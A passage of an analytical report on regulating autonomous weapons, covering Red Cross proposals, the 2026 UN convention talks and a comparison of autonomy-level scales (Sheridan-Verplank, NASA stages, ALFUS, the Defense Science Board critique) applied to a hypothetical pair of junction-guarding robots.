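The Red Cross took a firmer line in 2021, when it called for new binding rules. It repeated the call in November 2026, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under the 2021 proposal, the restricted weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, for a limited time and with a human able to step in.

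The Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would probably cover levels 4 and 5, where the machine determines what counts as a target. It could also cover a level 3 weapon whose recognition software is used on objects unlike its training images. The Red Cross doesn't use levels, so matching the ban to them is an interpretation.

### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

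Adevărul reports that in September 2026 negotiators removed several provisions from a draft text after about 15 hours of pressure from the United States and Russia. One provision would have required a person to verify any AI-identified target before an attack. In effect, weapons that use AI to find targets could not have exceeded level 2. Another would have required autonomous weapons to work predictably and safely.

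The Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the treaty's members instead agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. A group of government experts will develop the text and recommend whether it should be binding.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The division doesn't follow the usual alliances. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays a *Guardian* report, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among those that preferred a non-binding text, and Ukraine, China and Iran among those that supported a new protocol or were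 open to one. It puts Australia in neither group.

Supporters could try another route. In October, 163 states backed a call to negotiate in a committee of the UN General Assembly, and some observers want a process outside the convention, where no country would have a veto. A treaty negotiated that way might come sooner, but it wouldn't bind states that stayed out, which could include the main producers of these weapons.

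### The same level with different legal answers

No rule described here uses the land scale, so the table below is approximate. The second column follows the 2023 directive.

| Targeting level | US directive | Article 36 | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Semi-autonomous or outside its categories; no senior review | Review of any new weapon | Outside the bans |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous; no senior review | Review, including what the operator can see before approving | Outside the bans if the human really chooses the target |
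| 3 | Autonomous, perhaps operator-supervised; senior review unless exempt | Review, including parameters and error rates | Ban if it targets people or is unpredictable; otherwise restrictions |
| 4 and 5 | As level 3 | Review, but target types aren't fixed in advance | Probably a ban as unpredictable |

The answers vary most at Level 3. A tank's active protection system, for example, fires at incoming rockets without human approval. The US directive exempts it from senior review, provided that the crew can shut it down before it does unacceptable damage. The Red Cross would be concerned mainly about people on foot near the tank.

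The junction robots are also at level 3 when they fire at gun trucks within preset limits, but under the US directive they would need both senior reviews because they aren't defending a base or vehicle against a sudden attack. The Red Cross's ban on targeting people wouldn't apply, because the target is the truck, even though its crew would probably die. But farmers use those tracks, so the robots would break the proposed limit on where they can be used. The same robots with the same software might satisfy that limit in an evacuated valley with guards on every road.

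Suppose the commander changes the target type from "light truck with a mounted machine gun" to "person carrying a rifle". The robots stay at level 3, with the same hardware. The Red Cross would ban this use anywhere, including in the evacuated valley. The US directive wouldn't ban it, but its exemption for defensive weapons could never cover it. Lawyers would also have to ask whether the software can recognise a wounded or surrendering soldier, or a farmer with a hunting rifle. The 300 clean trials wouldn't help them, because they tested whether the robots could pick out gun trucks. An approval should list the target types, places and software version next to the level, and it should lapse when any of them changes.

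## Choosing between this scale and other ways to describe autonomy

The level may seem like the least useful part of an approval if the approval must also list target types, places and the software version. Psychologists and engineers were describing how people and machines share work decades before J3016, and some of their methods record things the land scale leaves out.

The junction robots illustrate the differences. On the land scale they are at level 3 for movement and decisions, because the operator orders a screen and the robots work out how to carry it out. Suppose they have two firing modes. In ask mode, a robot proposes a target and fires only if the operator approves, which is level 2 for targeting. In preset mode, a robot that sees a gun truck within the commander's limits announces it, waits 10 seconds and fires unless the operator stops it, which is level 3.

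### Ten levels for one decision

The oldest of these methods comes from work on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. They favoured adding modest computer help and leaving the planning to people, because no robot could yet do such work entirely alone.

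Their scale describes a single decision. The first two columns below shorten the version in Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO book for defence policymakers. The other two apply the scale to the decision to fire at a gun truck.

| Level | What the computer does | At the junction | Land scale, targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The operator finds the truck on camera and fires | 0 or 1 |
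| 2 | Lists all the options | The robot marks every vehicle in view | 0 or 1 |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It marks vehicles that may carry guns | 0 or 1 |
| 4 | Suggests one | It marks one truck; the operator aims and fires | 0 or 1 |
| 5 | Acts if the human approves | It fires after approval | 2 |
| 6 | Acts unless the human vetoes in time | It fires after 10 seconds | 3 to 5 |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the human | It fires, then reports | 3 to 5 |
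| 8 | Acts, and tells the human if asked | It fires and keeps a log | 3 to 5 |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to tell the human | It reports only shots that its software considers important | 3 to 5 |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | It fires and accepts no order to stop | 3 to 5 |

Ask mode is at level 5 and preset mode at level 6. If the designers removed the 10-second wait, preset mode would move to level 7, but its land scale rating would still be 3. The ten levels therefore show whether anyone can stop a shot and whether anyone is told about it afterwards, which the land scale omits. They also suit the SGR-A1 sentry gun better. Its alert mode is at about level 4 because the gun finds the person, but its land scale rating is 1, the same as for a tank gun whose gunner does all the searching.

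The land scale better describes what a machine may shoot at. One robot might be allowed to fire only at two gun trucks, while another works out its own target types from its mission. If both fire first and report afterwards, they are at level 7 on the older scale, but on the land scale the first is at level 3 and the second at level 5.

A whole robot also needs several ratings, one for each decision. The operator alone decides that the robots should screen the junction (level 1), while the robots choose their own positions and report them (level 7). The rater must name the decision being rated, because "level 7" could otherwise refer to parking behind a hedge or to shooting at a truck.

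Shortened versions of the scale can also be misleading. According to the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020), the American Bureau of Shipping merged the ten levels into four and described levels 6 and 7 together as "human in the loop". At level 6 the person has only a veto, which Scharre and Horowitz would call being on the loop, and at level 7 the person learns of the shot only after the robot has fired.

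### Four stages of information processing

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which is meant to help designers choose what to automate and how far. The model has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage gets its own level of automation.

A rater also needs to know what each level means at each stage. Proud, Hart and Mrozinski wrote a guide to this for NASA's Johnson Space Center in 2003, and Williams and Scharre reprint it. It has eight levels, and its stages are observe, orient, decide and act. The human does most of the work at levels 1 and 2, and the computer works with the human at levels 3 to 5. At levels 6 to 8, the computer works independently and shows the human less and less information.

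| Stage | Ask mode | Preset mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | 5 | 5 | The robots filter what they see and send pictures only of proposed targets |
| Orient | 4 | 5 | The software labels the truck; the operator interprets the picture in ask mode but only keeps an eye on the label in preset mode |
| Decide | 3 | 7 | The operator's choice prevails in ask mode; in preset mode the robot chooses and gives no reasons |
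| Act | 3 | 4 | The robot fires after approval in ask mode and after a fixed time for a veto in preset mode |

The observe row is the most useful because it is the same in both modes. The operator still sees only what the software selects when the system goes from targeting level 3 down to level 2 on the land scale, even though that change seems to put a human back in charge. To let her catch targets the software missed, a designer has to lower the observe level, which means sending much more video.

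The targeting column can't express the earlier advice to automate information more than decisions, but the four stages can.

NASA's guide doesn't fit weapons perfectly. At level 6 of the act stage, the computer acts and the human can override it afterwards. That may work for a valve on a spacecraft, but not for a gun, because a human can't call back a bullet once it has been fired.

Williams and Scharre raise the more general problem that the ratings depend on how the rater divides up the functions. The same robot gets a different profile if "find the truck" and "decide whether it is hostile" are counted as one function instead of two. Four stages with eight levels each also give 4,096 possible profiles, far too many for a shorthand.

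Bureau Veritas, which certifies ships, uses a simpler version. As the National Academies describe it, a rater marks each stage "human" or "system", and the pattern gives one of five degrees, A0 to A4. Ask mode would be A2, where the system does everything except make the final decision, and preset mode would be A3. The boundary between A2 and A3 closely matches the one between targeting levels 2 and 3. However, A3 and A4 both have "system" at all four stages and differ only in whether the system always informs the human.

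### ALFUS

ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems) is the only one of these methods that scores how hard the job is. A working group from several US government agencies began it in 2003, and its first client was the US Army's Future Combat Systems programme. The group's definitions, published in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, ed., 2004), base a machine's autonomy on the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its environment and how much it interacts with people. Later versions call the last of these human independence, so that less interaction gives a higher score.

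A rater breaks the mission into tasks, scores each task on all three scales and combines the scores, weighting them by importance. The result can be a detailed set of scores or a single number from 0 to 10. The example below uses invented scores and equal weights.

| Task | Mission complexity | Environmental difficulty | Human independence, ask mode | Human independence, preset mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
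| Drive to the junction | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Watch both tracks | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Engage gun trucks | 6 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Average | 4.3 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 7.3 |

Averaging the three scales gives 5.2 for ask mode and 5.8 for preset mode. If the robots in ask mode can do the same job in thick woods at night, and this adds three points to each environmental score, their average rises to 6.2. Working in the woods therefore raises the average more than removing human approval does. A lawyer who saw only the averages would mistakenly worry more about the robots that ask before every shot than about those that fire without human approval.

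The separate scores are much more useful. Robots that work in fields by day and robots that work in woods at night get different scores for environment, instead of both being labelled "some scenarios". Under ALFUS, Milani's Roomba would get a high score for independence and low scores for mission and environment, and nobody would have to decide whether its simple rules make it automatic or autonomous.

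The scoring requires a lot of judgement. Two raters could easily disagree about whether a ditch should score 5 or 7, so they need written criteria for every score. The terms can also cause confusion. The National Academies quote a 2008 ALFUS definition of teleoperation that includes continuously giving a machine "incremental goals". An operator who marks one waypoint after another would be teleoperating under that definition, although the robot could be at level 2 on the land scale.

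### The case for dropping levels

The US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the Pentagon to stop using levels altogether. The board's task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels and called them "counter-productive" because they focus on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together. It also thought that levels wrongly imply that machine intelligence comes in distinct grades and that a vehicle can stay at one level for a whole mission.

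The task force proposed a framework with three parts instead. "Cognitive echelon" covers who does the thinking at each level of command, "mission timelines" cover how the division of work changes from one phase to the next, and "trade spaces" cover what a designer gives up to gain something else. For the robots in ask mode, the division of work might look like this:

| Phase | Robots | Operator | Company commander |
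|---|---|---|---|
| Drive out | Choose a route, with guns safe | Helps a robot that gets stuck | Confirms that the area is clear |
| Watch | Report people and vehicles | Checks the reports | Decides whether to wake the company |
| Gun truck approaches | Propose a target | Approves or refuses | Tells the operator where friendly patrols are |
| Link fails | Hold fire; one robot drives back | Tries to restore contact | Decides whether to send soldiers forward |

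The last column has no counterpart on the land scale, which refers to only one person, the "human". Yet the operator's approval may be worthless if the commander forgets to mention a patrol. The table also helps in weighing trade-offs. For example, an operator who has to check every report as well as every target can supervise fewer robots.

The objection about whole missions is the easiest to answer, because a rater can give each mode or phase its own profile. The objection about intelligence is only partly fair, because Milani deliberately left out how the machine works, but his progression from carrying out a technique to a task and then a mission does sound like a ranking of intelligence. The objection about teamwork applies most strongly to his table, because its supervision columns cover numbers of machines and minutes but leave out what the operator needs to see or know.

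The advice had some influence. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a Pentagon briefing, repeated the proposed framework three years later. But new numbered scales kept appearing, and by 2020 the National Academies could list several for ships alone.

### Kaber and his critics

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people use machines, took up the argument in 2018. David Kaber of North Carolina State University wrote the lead article in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, and other experts replied. According to a summary in EE World, an engineering publication, Kaber noted several criticisms of levels:

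- Designers should not use some levels at all.
- Levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome.
- Levels don't address the right design question.

The point about responsibility matters most for weapons. A rating of targeting 3 means that nobody approved the shot, but it doesn't determine whether the commander, the maker or the tester should be held responsible if the shot kills a farmer. At level 2 the operator approved the shot, so people may blame her even if she saw only a red box with a label.

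Sheridan, who helped create the ten levels, replied that a science of dividing work between people and machines may be "an unachievable objective". He expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art, and trial and error. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning thought research based on levels had lost momentum and was approaching a crisis. John Lee suggested looking at a system from several perspectives may work better than refining the single question of "who does what". Evan Byrne was more hopeful and expected better knowledge of human behaviour to strengthen the models.

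Lee's suggestion seems the most practical for land weapons, since the methods above produce different warnings about the same two robots. Sheridan's reply is a good reason to test a design with soldiers before trusting any table. But neither reply is a reason for a buyer to stop asking who approves each shot. The critics were mainly concerned with design, and a description too crude to guide a designer can still be good enough to exclude a weapon from a tender.

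### Criticism of J3016

Kaber also disagreed with J3016 about level 3. EE World reports that he wanted more human involvement there, particularly in navigating, watching the surroundings, monitoring the system and stepping in. His view fits the takeover experiments described earlier, in which the people with the least to do had the most collisions.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task* (1999), which predates J3016, discusses intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved so that they stay aware of what is going on. J3016's level 3 is also an intermediate level, but the user has almost nothing to do until something goes wrong.

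Placing level 3 between levels 2 and 4 makes it look like a normal step toward more automation, although SAE International can fairly answer that it describes level 3 without recommending it and that a carmaker may skip from level 2 to level 4. Mary Cummings, another of the experts who replied to Kaber, warned that partly capable cars could be very dangerous until they handle uncertainty at least as well as people do.

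Readers can also take a higher level to mean a better system, although SAE International rejects this reading. Williams and Scharre explain that levels were created partly to help defence leaders track whether programmes had met their goals for more autonomy, and on such a scale every step up counts as progress. But a step up can also bring new dangers. At level 7 of Bruce Clough's scale for drones, the aircraft predicts what will happen nearby on the battlefield. Williams and Scharre point out that a wrong prediction could lead it to attack a friendly position.

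SAE International kept the numbers in its September 2026 edition, so this misreading is likely to persist. One remedy is to name the levels with words instead. A British code of practice for uncrewed ships, which the National Academies reproduce, uses "operated", "directed", "delegated" and "monitored", among others. Readers are less likely to think "delegated" means a better product than they are with "level 3", and the word reminds them that a person delegated the task.

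The National Academies also report that car levels are not considered directly transferable to ships, because operating at sea is so different. The same is true of operating on a battlefield. Milani largely avoided this problem by replacing the driving columns, but anyone who applies J3016 itself to a weapon will face it.

### What the land scale does well

Despite these criticisms, the land scale has some advantages. A reader can learn it in a few minutes, and "movement 3, targeting 2" is short enough to say over a radio. It also sets out who does what in plain terms, so a soldier can spot a false claim without knowing how the software works.

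Milani's table is less open than most scales to the objection that one number hides too much, because its columns give each function its own level. Williams and Scharre recommend saying "system with autonomous functions" instead of "autonomous system", and a profile of separate levels puts that advice into practice. The objection applies again only if someone reduces the profile to a single number.

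The land scale also covers more of the problems an army faces than the older methods do. The ten levels and the four stages do not cover how many robots one person can supervise or who recovers a robot from a ditch. ALFUS accounts for contact with people, but combines it with terrain and mission in its total score.

### Which method to use

The land scale is the best choice for a briefing if the speaker gives a profile and says what the targeting level means. The speaker can say "They plan their own screen, but a person approves every shot" in about five seconds. A general with ten minutes for the whole programme won't remember a four-stage profile, and she won't know what an ALFUS total of 5.2 means.

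The four stages, used with a table of phases like the one for the Defense Science Board's framework, work better than the land scale for design decisions. Designers have to choose what the operator sees, when she sees it and how long she has to respond. The land scale can't help with these choices, because many systems with different screens and alarms would all be at level 2.

The separate ALFUS scales are a good way to plan the conditions for a trial. Testers can start with an easy mission on easy ground, then make either the mission or the ground harder, but not both at once, and record how often a human steps in. This would show whether the robots fail because of the ground or the mission. Testers should not report the combined ALFUS score, and they still need to set limits on wrong engagements and missed targets, since none of these methods sets a pass mark.

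The ten levels are the most useful guide to wording a policy rule, because they separate approval from a veto. "A human must control the weapon" could describe anything from level 1 to level 6, while "a human must approve each engagement before the weapon fires" allows nothing above level 5. The rule should use the approval wording rather than a level number, since an official could confuse level 5 of the ten with level 5 on Milani's scale, where the machine needs no approval.
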